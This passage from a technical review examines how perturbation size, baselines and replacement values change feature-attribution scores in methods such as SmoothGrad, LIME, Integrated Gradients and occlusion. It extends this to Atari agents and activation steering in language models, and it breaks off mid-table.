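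Wide noise also creates impossible inputs. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied 20% noise to 1,000 photographs and found that 12.62% of the resulting pixel values lay outside the valid range, with some in every photograph. The paper's alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own σ. At the recommended setting, σ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, divided by about 2.24. In the paper's worked example, this lowers the expected share of out-of-range values from 16% to 1.4%.

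However, AdaptGrad mixes perturbation sizes within a single map. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 gets noise with a σ of 0.22, and a bright one at 0.95 gets noise with a σ of 0.022. A completely black or white pixel gets no noise of its own. Two pixels in the same map can have different scores partly because one is brighter, so the map is harder to read as a ranking of pixel importance.

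Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the σ at which the frequencies that pass the filter best match those of the classifier. This rule would stop analysts from picking whichever map they like, but it didn't clearly improve the maps. In a deletion test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, squared SmoothGrad scored 0.157 with the usual 10% noise and 0.187 with a σ optimised for each image. Lower scores are better in this test, because they mean that removing the top-ranked pixels reduces the classifier's confidence faster. Using a different σ for each image also makes scores harder to compare between images.

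Researchers still follow the advice from 2017. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5% to 20%, chosen partly by inspecting maps at several levels. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) use 10% in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*.

### LIME's kernel width

LIME computes importance scores without gradients. It creates many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. The kernel width determines how quickly the weight falls with distance, so it acts as the perturbation size.

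For images, LIME makes the copies by replacing random patches, usually with their average colour. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives the default width as 0.25. By its formula, a copy with half its patches replaced has 50% of the intact image's weight at that width, but only 1.4% at a width of 0.1. As the width grows, the copies' weights become nearly equal, and a patch's coefficient approaches the average output with the patch present minus the average with it replaced. About half of the other patches are also replaced in those copies, so the score describes images very unlike the original.

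Amoukou and Brunel measured how much the width matters on 1,000 German credit records with 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the records and computed LIME coefficients for the rest, first at a standard width, the median distance between records, and then at half that width. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign, so those features seemed to support a prediction at one width and count against it at the other.

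Very small widths cause a different problem. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, 2022) found that every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1 for a random forest trained on wine data. Almost none of the copies carry much weight at that width. LIME also penalises large coefficients by default, and the penalty probably dominates when there is so little data to outweigh it. A zero score from LIME can therefore come from the width alone, just as it can come from a step too small to change an agent's action. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) also proves that an important feature's coefficient can become zero depending on the width.

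Researchers disagree about how to choose the width. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) recommends large widths because the coefficients settle there, whereas they vanish at small widths and can change sign in between. *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that a larger width makes repeated runs agree better but makes the linear model fit worse. In a simulation with a known structure, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) recovers that structure more clearly with smaller widths. *Green LIME* (2025) says the choice is still under discussion and that a reasonable width is hard to specify when nobody knows the shape of the model. Stable coefficients are not enough to justify a large width, since they may describe how the model behaves on inputs far from the one being explained.

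### When LIME and SmoothGrad agree

LIME and SmoothGrad look unrelated, but they can compute the same thing. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a simplified version called C-LIME, for continuous features. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input, gives every noisy copy the same weight and fits a linear model without a penalty. They prove that with enough samples its coefficients equal the SmoothGrad scores at the same σ. For feature i, both are

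cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

Here a is a noisy copy of the input, and the covariance measures how much the feature and the output vary together. For x³, the covariance is 3x²σ² + 3σ⁴. Dividing by σ² gives 3x² + 3σ², which is the earlier SmoothGrad score.

An analyst with access to gradients and one without can therefore get comparable scores if they use the same σ. The proof relies on Stein's lemma, which requires a function without jumps, so the equality fails for decision trees. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.1 from the input, the C-LIME coefficient is about 2.4 at σ = 0.1 and 0.4 at σ = 1. SmoothGrad gives zero at both values of σ because the slope is zero at almost every sample.

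Agarwal and colleagues also connect σ to explanation stability. If no gradient of the model is longer than G, moving the input by a small distance changes the expected score vector by at most G/(2σ) times that distance. Halving σ doubles this limit. For the ReLU, the limit is 0.5/σ per unit of x, and the SmoothGrad score changes by up to 0.4/σ. More noise can thus make explanations more stable between similar inputs, but the scores then describe a wider neighbourhood. With few samples, more noise can instead make explanations less stable. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, scores converged faster with smaller values of σ and gave stable explanations from fewer samples.

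### Integrated Gradients and the distance to the baseline

Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but along a straight line that starts at a baseline x′ and ends at the input x. Its score for feature i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line)

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes these two factors as the distance to the baseline and the accumulated gradient. The baseline affects both. For a model with only one feature, the score equals the raw change f(x) − f(x′). Dividing it by the distance gives a rate score whose perturbation size is that distance.

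The same holds for models without interactions, such as the earlier f = 2x₁ + 5x₂² at the input (1, 0). The scores are 0.2 and −0.05 with the baseline (0.9, −0.1), and 2 and −5 with the baseline (0, −1). Their absolute values equal the raw changes for δ = 0.1 and δ = 1, so the ranking reverses in the same way.

When features interact, the baseline also affects how the method divides the total. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 2), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature a score of 1, while the baseline (1, 0) gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 2. Both pairs of scores add up to 2, the change in output, so you couldn't detect the change of baseline by checking the total.

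*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the effect of distance from the baseline in Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations. The baseline is the system's mean state, and all three variables get low scores near the centre of the region the system moves through. States there tend to be close to the mean, so the formula should give low scores whether or not the variables matter there. The paper describes an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes the question explicit, but warns that a mean state may never occur in reality.

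With a zero baseline, a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background would get a map that gives the ball no importance, because black pixels usually have the value zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that part of the line from a zero baseline to the input can lie outside the training data, where the gradients are unreliable.

In one recent test on 500 photographs, the baseline even affected which method scored best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares its method with Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients, which follows a different path. The table gives each method's DiffID score, which measures how well its map ranks pixels by their effect on the classifier. Higher scores are better.

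| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Guided | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

The score of Integrated Gradients nearly doubles when the baseline changes from zero to blurred. The guided method performs better than Integrated Gradients with two of the three baselines and worse with the third.

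The baseline seems to matter less in some tasks. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tested several baselines on a text model and found that explanation quality depended only weakly on the choice of baseline. But scores can differ in value and still do equally well on a quality measure, so this doesn't show that scores from different baselines are interchangeable.

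*FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, usually drawn from the dataset, instead of using just one. The spread of the data then sets the perturbation size, so the feature scores for the same prediction change if the analyst draws baselines from different patients or photographs.

Myana and colleagues keep a black baseline but divide each change in output among the features differently. A feature's share depends on its squared gradient and on a temperature setting, τ. If two features have gradients of 2 and 1 at some point on the path, the first gets 73% of the change there at τ = 3, nearly all of it at τ = 0.3 and about half at τ = 300. They report much more stable maps, but they couldn't derive the best τ from their theory, so they tuned it by experiment. The analyst still has to choose a baseline, and now a temperature as well.

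### Eight methods as linear fits

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) puts all these methods into one framework, called local function approximation. Each method finds the linear model that best approximates f in some neighbourhood of the input. Some methods fit the linear model to the outputs of f, and others fit it to the gradients of f. SmoothGrad fits gradients. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the constant gradient with the smallest expected squared distance to the gradients of f is their average, which is what SmoothGrad computes.

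| Method | How it varies the input | What the linear model matches | What acts as the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | adds normal noise, σ → 0 | gradients | fixed at zero |
| SmoothGrad | adds normal noise | gradients | σ |
| C-LIME | adds normal noise | outputs | σ |
| Gradient × Input | multiplies all features by a number close to 1 | gradients | shrinks to zero |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies all features by a number from 0 to 1 | gradients | distance to zero |
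| LIME | sets random features to zero | outputs | distance to zero and kernel width |
| KernelSHAP | sets random features to zero, with weights from game theory | outputs | distance to zero |
| Occlusion | removes one feature at a time | outputs | distance to zero |

Methods with similar neighbourhoods tend to give similar scores. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar scores, and the five methods that scale features or set them to zero also gave scores similar to one another. Garreau and Mardaoui likewise found that, for sufficiently smooth image models, LIME's score for a patch is close to the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels.

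### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues then prove that no linear explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model itself is linear. They first define the distance d between the model f and the class of linear models. A linear model's worst loss is its largest loss against f at any input, and d is the smallest worst loss among all linear models. For f = x² between −1 and 1, with squared error as the loss, the best linear model is the constant 0.5. Its largest error is 0.5, at −1, 0 and 1, so d is 0.5² = 0.25.

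By the theorem, any linear explanation that fits f closely in one neighbourhood has a largest loss of at least d in some other neighbourhood. This is because every linear model has a loss of at least d at some input, and the other neighbourhood can be any that contains this input. For example, the gradient of x² at x = 0 gives the flat line y = 0. The loss of this line is at most 0.0001 within 0.1 of x = 0, but it reaches 1 at x = 1.

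The theorem requires the loss to be zero exactly when the explanation matches the model throughout the neighbourhood, but it allows a model of any shape and any kind of first neighbourhood. Its conclusion is correspondingly weak, because the second neighbourhood may lie far from the data, in a region nobody cares about, and d may be tiny if the model is nearly linear.

The theorem also concerns fit, not whether scores change with size. For example, it applies to x₁·x₂ because no linear model matches that function everywhere. The linear approximation gets worse with distance, but the SmoothGrad scores are x₂ and x₁ at every σ, because the gradient is linear and the noise averages out.

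If f is linear, d is zero, and the theorem reduces to the statement that the loss is at least zero somewhere, which is always true. One linear model then fits every neighbourhood, so SmoothGrad returns the same coefficients for small and large σ.

Scores from different methods can disagree even for a linear model. Han and colleagues point out that, for such a model, methods that scale features or set them to zero return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. In the investment model C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the gradient and SmoothGrad both give 1.05 and 10. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 105,000 and 10,000, which reverses the ranking. The gradient and SmoothGrad scores are how much C rises when one dollar is added to each investment, while the Integrated Gradients scores are how much C falls when all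 the money in that investment is lost.

Testing the explanations can't show which neighbourhood is best, because the tests perturb the input too. Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how far the prediction moved, since changing unimportant features should have little effect. When they set those features to zero, the methods that scale or remove features did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The deletion test that Mehrpanah and colleagues used also removes pixels completely, so it may favour noise levels that suit large changes over those that suit small ones.

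## What does size mean when parts of an image are covered or blurred?

A single number, δ, describes how much an analyst changes a feature such as age or blood pressure. Covering part of a photograph changes thousands of pixel values at once, by different amounts, so no single number fully describes the perturbation.

The simplest method is occlusion, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits to Zeiler and Fergus. The analyst slides a plain patch across the image and records how far the class probability falls at each position. The distance between positions is called the stride. To draw the map, the analyst plots each fall at the centre of its patch and interpolates between these points.

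If the probability of "dog" drops from 0.95 to 0.40 when the patch covers the dog's head and to 0.93 when it covers some grass, the scores are 0.55 and 0.02. The method doesn't divide these changes by the size of the patch. For an image 224 pixels wide, a 29-pixel patch and a stride of 3 give 66 positions in each direction, so the classifier runs 4,356 times.

Each score describes the effect of one patch while the rest of the image stays visible. If the classifier can recognise the dog from either its head or its body, covering one of them may change very little. This is saturation again, and only a patch large enough to cover both would reveal it.

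### Area, contrast, blur and overlap

Most methods that cover or blur an image use the same formula for each pixel:

new value = (1 − m)·(original value) + m·(replacement value)

The mask m is 1 inside the patch, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along any soft edges. Each pixel's value changes by m·(replacement − original). The patch's area determines how many pixels change, and the contrast between the original and the replacement determines by how much. If the replacement is a blurred copy of the image, the contrast depends on the blur radius and on how much detail the region contains.

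The square root of the sum of the squared changes combines area and contrast into a single length, but very different perturbations can have the same length.

| Patch | Change in each pixel | Length of the whole change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.5 | 10 |

The perturbations in the top two rows have the same length, but one hides a small area and the other fades an area four times as large. A classifier could easily react to one and not the other.

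The contrast also varies across an image. According to *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), many studies of satellite and aerial images use one constant replacement value, often zero. Zero is black in a colour image, so covering a patch with it barely changes a dark forest but greatly changes a bright roof.

The stride determines how many positions the map contains and how much neighbouring patches overlap, without changing the score at any given position. But some software gives each pixel the average score of all the patches that covered it. Together, those patches extend almost a full patch width from the pixel in every direction, so its score depends on an area nearly twice as wide as the patch.

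### Changing only the patch size

Bansal and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of patch size by keeping the replacement and the stride fixed. In a picture of a tennis ball 19 pixels wide on a black background, the highlighted region grew well beyond the ball as they enlarged the patch from 5 to 53 pixels. If any contact with the ball lowers the probability, a 5-pixel patch gives a region 23 pixels wide and a 53-pixel patch gives one 71 pixels wide. When they enlarged the ball to 84 pixels, the maps for patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels were blank because each patch hid too little of the ball.

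They then used the 1,735 photographs from their SmoothGrad test and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a version of each trained to resist small changes to pixels. In one test, they compared maps made with a 29-pixel patch to those made with patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. In another, they compared a 53-pixel patch with patches of 52 and 54 pixels. They measured similarity by rank correlation, the correlation between the directions of edges in the maps, and the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical maps. The table gives the average structural similarity.

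| Classifier | Patches of 5 to 53 pixels | Patches of 52 to 54 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| GoogLeNet, resistant | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, resistant | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Resistant training made SmoothGrad maps much more consistent, but it didn't reliably do so here. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because these classifiers resist small changes to individual pixels but not the removal of whole patches. The high value for ordinary ResNet-50 is hard to interpret, since two nearly blank maps count as similar.

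Even a change of one pixel affected how well the maps located the main object. For the ordinary classifiers, a photograph's localisation error varied with a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.12, about a quarter of the average error. (The paper's text says about 10% of the average, but its table gives a quarter.)

Dataset averages can hide these changes. If one photograph's error rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and another's falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the average stays at 0.4. GoogLeNet's average error was 0.35 for patches of 52 to 54 pixels and 0.34 for patches of 5 to 53 pixels, but over the wider range the error for a single photograph had a standard deviation of 0.22. The average changed more on another measure, for which the researchers revealed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the probability recovered. GoogLeNet's average score was 0.51 for the narrow range and 0.41 for the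 wide one.

Anastasia Schlegel and Ronny Hänsch tested an even wider range of sizes in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (July 2026). Their neural network maps floods by labelling each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. The images are 512 × 512 pixels and come from a collection of about 450, covering eleven floods. A patch's score is how much covering it lowers the average probability of water across the area the network had labelled as water, excluding the patch itself. A negative score means covering the patch made the network more confident.

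The experiments used square patches 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, with a stride of either the full width or half of it, and superpixels of matching sizes. Superpixels are irregular segments that follow the outlines in the image. The replacement was always the average value of the background. A 128-pixel patch covers 1/16 of the image, so patches of that size need 16 runs per image without overlap. An 8-pixel patch covers 1/4,096 of the image, so those patches need 4,096 runs.

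Scores fell as the patches shrank, but different shapes of similar size gave scores in the same range. Patch size also changed which parts of the image seemed to matter, because a large patch can cover both water and land. Suppose a 32-pixel patch covers river that contributes 0.04 and land that contributes −0.03. If the effects add up, the patch scores 0.01, and the river looks almost irrelevant. Dividing by the area wouldn't help, because the two contributions have already mostly cancelled. Smaller patches and superpixels that followed the riverbank separated water from land better. The researchers compared these maps by eye, so the study doesn't measure how much of the disagreement came from size.

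### Changing only the replacement

Schlegel and Hänsch also tried five replacements with patches 32 pixels wide. They sorted the images into five groups by the amount and shape of the water and by the scores themselves. The table shows the usual sign of the scores in one group, mostly images of wide rivers and large stretches of water.

| Replacement | Water | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in the data | positive | positive, usually higher |
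| Average background value | positive | negative |
| One random value based on the surrounding pixels | positive | negative |
| A patch from another image | positive | negative |
| The same pixels in random order | negative | positive |

The maps contradict each other even though the patches are the same size. Filling the patches with the average background value makes water seem to support the prediction and land seem to interfere with it. Shuffling the pixels gives the opposite result.

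The replacements test different changes to the scene. Replacing water with the average background value makes it look like land. The lowest value resembles water in the network's input, because water appears dark on radar, so using it in a field adds what looks like a very dark pool. Shuffling keeps every brightness value but destroys their arrangement, which matters most along shorelines and in narrow rivers. The two random replacements gave maps similar to the average background value's, probably because most of the dataset is background.

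To compare the maps, the researchers plotted each pixel's score against its distance from the water's edge. They judged the plots by eye and gave no measure of agreement. In some places the paper describes the patches behind these plots as overlapping, and in others as non-overlapping.

They then tested whether the maps were faithful, meaning that the highest-scoring regions drove the prediction. Using 44 images without heavy cloud, they removed regions in order of their scores and measured how well the predicted water matched the labelled water, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a map is faithful, this match should fall early and steeply. They replaced water with the average land value and land with the average water value, rather than using random noise, which the network classified as water.

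The maps made with the lowest value did badly because they ranked land above water. In the group with the most water, the match stayed near 0.8 and fell clearly only after about 60% of the regions had been removed. In two groups with little water, it fell clearly only after 85–95%. The average background value did much better in two of the five groups. The match fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of removals in the wide-river group, and within the first 10% in the group with the least water. In the other three groups, the maps made with the average value also ranked land first, and the match fell late.

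Shuffling appeared faithful in the three groups with small or narrow water bodies, but Schlegel and Hänsch warn that this may be a coincidence. Shuffling mixes water and land in these scenes, so the network may be reacting to the broken boundary between them. No single replacement was the most faithful in every group. The test may also favour the average background value, because the test removes water in the same way.

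The study tested different patch sizes with only one replacement and compared replacements at only one patch size. It therefore can't show whether the contradictions would shrink with 8-pixel patches or grow with 128-pixel ones.

### How size and replacement interact

The effect of the fill colour depends on segment size. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than painting every segment the same colour, and that the difference grew as the segments became smaller. Small segments are more uniform, so their average colour is closer to the original. With one-pixel segments, the average colour changes nothing, whereas a black fill still changes any pixel that isn't black.

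Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, varied both settings. They were concerned that covered images are off-distribution, so the classifier's output may reflect the strangeness of the image rather than the loss of the object. They proposed the "reference out-of-model-scope" (R-OMS) score, which is the average probability of the originally predicted class as they cover random parts of an image, from none of it to all of it. For example, if that probability is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 as the covered share rises in steps of 25%, the score is 0.52. They treat a high score as a sign that the covered images are reliable.

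The table shows how much the R-OMS score varied with each choice.

| Choice | Variation in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.188 |
| Number of segments | 0.074 |
| Classifier | 0.055 |
| Shape of segments | 0.037 |

Dividing an image into more segments makes each piece smaller. The comparison keeps the total covered area the same, so it separates the effect of piece size from the effect of how much of the image is covered. What replaced the covered pieces mattered about two and a half times as much as their size.

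The effect of size also depended on what replaced the removed pieces. With simple replacements, such as the average colour of the dataset, larger pieces gave higher R-OMS scores. Many small squares of one colour can make a classifier detect a checkerboard. With inpainting, where software fills the gap to match its surroundings, smaller pieces gave higher scores because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. An analyst therefore can't say small patches are more reliable without naming the replacement.

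Training also made a large difference to how classifiers reacted to plain patches. Of two classifiers with the same ResNet-50 architecture, the one with the more elaborate training often recognised the object even in heavily covered images.

A high R-OMS score is incomplete evidence of reliability because the score partly measures how weak the perturbation is. A perturbation that changes nothing would get the highest score, and so would inpainting that redraws the missing part of the dog. An analyst therefore also has to check that the perturbation removed what it was meant to remove.

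Blücher and colleagues next ran 40 versions of a test that ranks explanation methods by removing pixels, using 100 photographs. The versions combined four numbers of segments (25 to 5,000), five replacements for the removed pixels and two classifiers. Removing the most important segments first gave 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first gave 23. Subtracting one result from the other, a measure called symmetric relevance gain, reduced the number of rankings to 7.

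In these tests, size mattered at least as much as the replacement. The researchers correlated each choice with how closely a ranking matched the most common ranking. When they removed the most important segments first, the correlation was 0.57 for both the number of segments and the replacement. When they removed the least important first, it was 0.53 for the number of segments and 0.41 for the replacement. Replacements have no natural order, so the researchers used whichever order gave the highest correlation, which favours the replacement in this comparison.

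*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) uses symmetric relevance gain to find out which steps of an image explanation matter most. Pihlgren and Främling tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 photographs and three classifiers. Every combination divided the image into about 49 segments and used the dataset's average colour as the replacement, so the study doesn't directly measure the effect of segment size or replacement.

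The amount of the image that the analyst covers at once varies. The table compares three ways of using about 50 runs per image, and higher values are better.

| Segments covered in each run | Share of the image covered | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 2% | 13.3% |
| Each with a probability of one half | about 50% | 16.0% or 6.8% |
| All but one | about 98% | 14.9% |

When about half the segments were covered, the result depended on the formula that turned the outputs into scores. With 50 runs, simple averages reached 16.0%, while the linear fits of LIME and SHAP, which have to estimate about 50 numbers from those runs, reached only 6.8%. With 4,000 or 8,000 runs, all four formulas reached between 24.0% and 25.8%.

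Overall, the formula mattered less than the segments and the choice of which ones to cover. RISE scores a segment by averaging the class probability over random masks that leave it visible. With square segments and one score per segment, it reached 15.9%. Giving each pixel its own score, weighted by how strongly each segment's soft-edged mask covered it, raised this to 17.6%. Also using segments that followed the outlines in the image raised it to 18.8%. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that studies comparing formulas can mislead if each formula is tested with its own segments and sampling.

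Some methods change the patch size as they run. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), a paper on very large images, describes one called HiPe. It covers a region with that region's average colour, then splits the region into smaller ones if its score is above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores. This saves time, but the final map can contain scores from patches of several sizes. The contrast between the original pixels and the covering colour also changes, because pixels in smaller regions tend to be closer to their region's average.

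### Blurring the screen of a game-playing agent

Blurring avoids putting a new object, such as a grey square, into the image. Bansal and colleagues varied the blur radius in Meaningful Perturbation, a method that searches for the smallest region that must be blurred to remove the predicted class. As the radius rose from 5 to 30, the maps for ordinary ResNet-50 became more scattered, while those for the resistant version became smoother and more concentrated. Comparing the two classifiers at a single radius would not show these opposite trends.

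Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, brought blurring to agents that play video games. Their agents see a screen of 80 × 80 pixels. The method mixes the screen with a blurred copy of itself, using a mask that is strongest at one point and fades with distance. The blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the mask one of 5. They centred the mask on every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 positions, and calculated

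score = ½ × (sum of the squared changes in the agent's action outputs)

The action outputs are the numbers that the agent converts into a probability for each action. The score is half the sum of the squared changes in these outputs, so if two of them change by 0.3 and −0.4 and the rest stay the same, the score is 0.125. Greydanus and colleagues compare the change in outputs to a finite-difference estimate of a slope, but the formula doesn't divide by the size of the perturbation. If the outputs respond linearly, doubling the difference between the screen and its blurred copy quadruples the score.

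The maps also depend on what blurring does to each object. In Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the map for one agent highlighted its own paddle but not the approaching ball. The researchers describe the blur as making the agent less certain of where the ball is. The ball's low score therefore means that the agent's choice hardly depended on the ball's exact position at that moment. Removing the ball altogether might have given a different result.

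*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared this method with occlusion, LIME, RISE and SARFA, which focuses on changes specific to the chosen action. The comparison used 1,000 screens from each of four games. The test starts with a fully covered screen, uncovers the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the agent's Q-value recovers. Huber and colleagues ran it with a black cover and with randomly coloured pixels.

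They also made occlusion maps with black and with grey patches, both 2 pixels wide, so only the replacement differed. Higher results are better.

| Game | Black patches, black test | Grey patches, black test | Black patches, random test | Grey patches, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 2.98 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 3.54 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.48 | −0.70 | 0.07 |
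| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.99 | −0.72 | −0.83 |

In three of the four games, maps made with black patches did best on the black test, and maps made with grey patches did best on the random test. For Pac-Man, the map made with black patches did worse on the random test than a map of random scores, which got 0.85. Black is close to the background colour in most of these games, so a black patch removes an object, while a grey patch adds something new.

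Blurring had the same problem. In Pac-Man, SARFA maps made with black circles scored 1.70 on a black test and −0.74 on a random one, while maps made with blurred circles scored 0.23 and 1.12. This version of the test measures the advantage of the chosen action over the others. Huber and colleagues conclude that each map shows only how sensitive the agent is to the particular perturbation used.

Their search for good settings gives some evidence about size. For occlusion, black patches had a combined score of 6.76 at a width of 1 pixel and 2.33 at 2 pixels, while grey patches 1 pixel wide scored 3.44. Doubling the width therefore lowered the score more than changing the colour did. For blurred circles, a radius of 2 pixels scored 3.08, compared with 2.21 for a radius of 1 and 0.94 for a radius of 3, so the smallest size wasn't always best. These scores come from only ten screens. The researchers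 then used 2-pixel patches for the main comparison because 1-pixel patches took about 11 seconds per map, which exceeded their three-second limit.

The replacement didn't cause every problem. When Huber and colleagues randomised the last layer of the agent's network, which determines the action, the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed surprisingly little. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, made the maps much more sensitive to the randomisation.

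An analyst can still compare maps by keeping the perturbation the same. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* follows agents through training on a fixed set of screens, so differences between the maps come from changes in the agent rather than from the size or colour of the objects. It also repeats its main results with other kinds of saliency map, because a trend could depend on the method used.

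## Does size matter when a network's internal activations are perturbed?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. A series of layers then updates this list. In each layer, attention heads copy information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, from which the model predicts the next token. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations.

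Researchers perturb activations to find out which components an output depends on, or to change the model's behaviour, which they call steering. An activation is usually a vector of thousands of numbers, so they measure the perturbation's size by the length of the vector they add or the angle by which they rotate the activation.

### Flat regions with sharp boundaries

Small perturbations of activations often have almost no effect. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned activations in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B towards various directions without changing their length, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. These later activations barely moved at small angles and moved further at larger ones.

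To compare directions, they looked for the smallest angle at which the response crossed a threshold. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivity differed by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure. The least responsive directions never reached the threshold, and the most responsive ones crossed it at tiny angles. Using the same angle for every direction causes a similar problem, because that angle may lie inside the flat region for one direction and far outside it for another.

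Scores based on small steps are misleading when the steps stay within a flat region. Suppose that moving an activation by δ along direction A gives some word a probability of 1/(1 + e^(10 − 2δ)), which is flat at first and rises steeply around δ = 5. Along direction B, the word's probability rises by 0.03 per unit of δ.

| δ | Raw change, A | Raw change, B | Rate score, A | Rate score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
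| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

B ranks first at small perturbation sizes and A at large ones. Shrinking δ until the score settles doesn't help, because A's score settles at about 0.0001.

How flat the region is depends on where the analyst perturbs the model and where they measure the result. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually changed one prompt's activation into the other's inside GPT-2 Large. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt and then switched abruptly to that of the second. For other pairs, it changed fairly steadily, so an analyst can't assume that every perturbation starts in a flat region. The flat regions were flatter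 and the switches sharper when more layers separated the perturbation from the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs fixed made the flat regions disappear, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that untrained models have no such regions, and that the boundaries become sharper with training and in larger models. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the network's units switched on or off. The flat regions therefore seem much larger than the linear pieces described earlier, and a perturbation can cross many of those pieces without changing the output much.

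*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes the flat regions as basins in which the layers pull nearby activations together. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, activations from real text lay in separate basins with a barrier between them, while artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one basin. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no flat regions around its artificial activations, but that study built them differently and used an older model. In both studies the starting activation mattered, so a step that doesn't affect a normal activation might affect one that the analyst has already corrupted.

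The length a perturbation needs to leave the flat region also depends on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built directions for concepts such as gender by subtracting the average activation for sentences like "She ran home" from the average for sentences like "He ran home". An equal mixture of two concept directions had to be longer than either one alone to leave the flat region. In their formula, if both directions are equally sensitive, the mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long, where p is an exponent they fitted to the data. For concept directions, the median p was 2.3, which makes the mixture about 5% longer, and p was above 2 in all six models they tested. For random directions, p was about 2, which means no difference in length. The effect is small, but a step just long enough to leave the flat region along either concept direction can fall short along their mixture.

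### Steering strength

Researchers usually steer a model by adding αv to an activation, where α is the steering strength. The vector v is often the average activation for text with some property minus the average for text without it.

Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English towards Chinese. They compared fixed strengths with one adapted to each input so that the activation landed in the middle of the neighbouring basin. They also found the best strength for each input by trying many and checking the output. The table shows the percentage of next tokens that were Chinese or in another language. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either.

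| Strength | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, other | Web text, Chinese | Web text, other |
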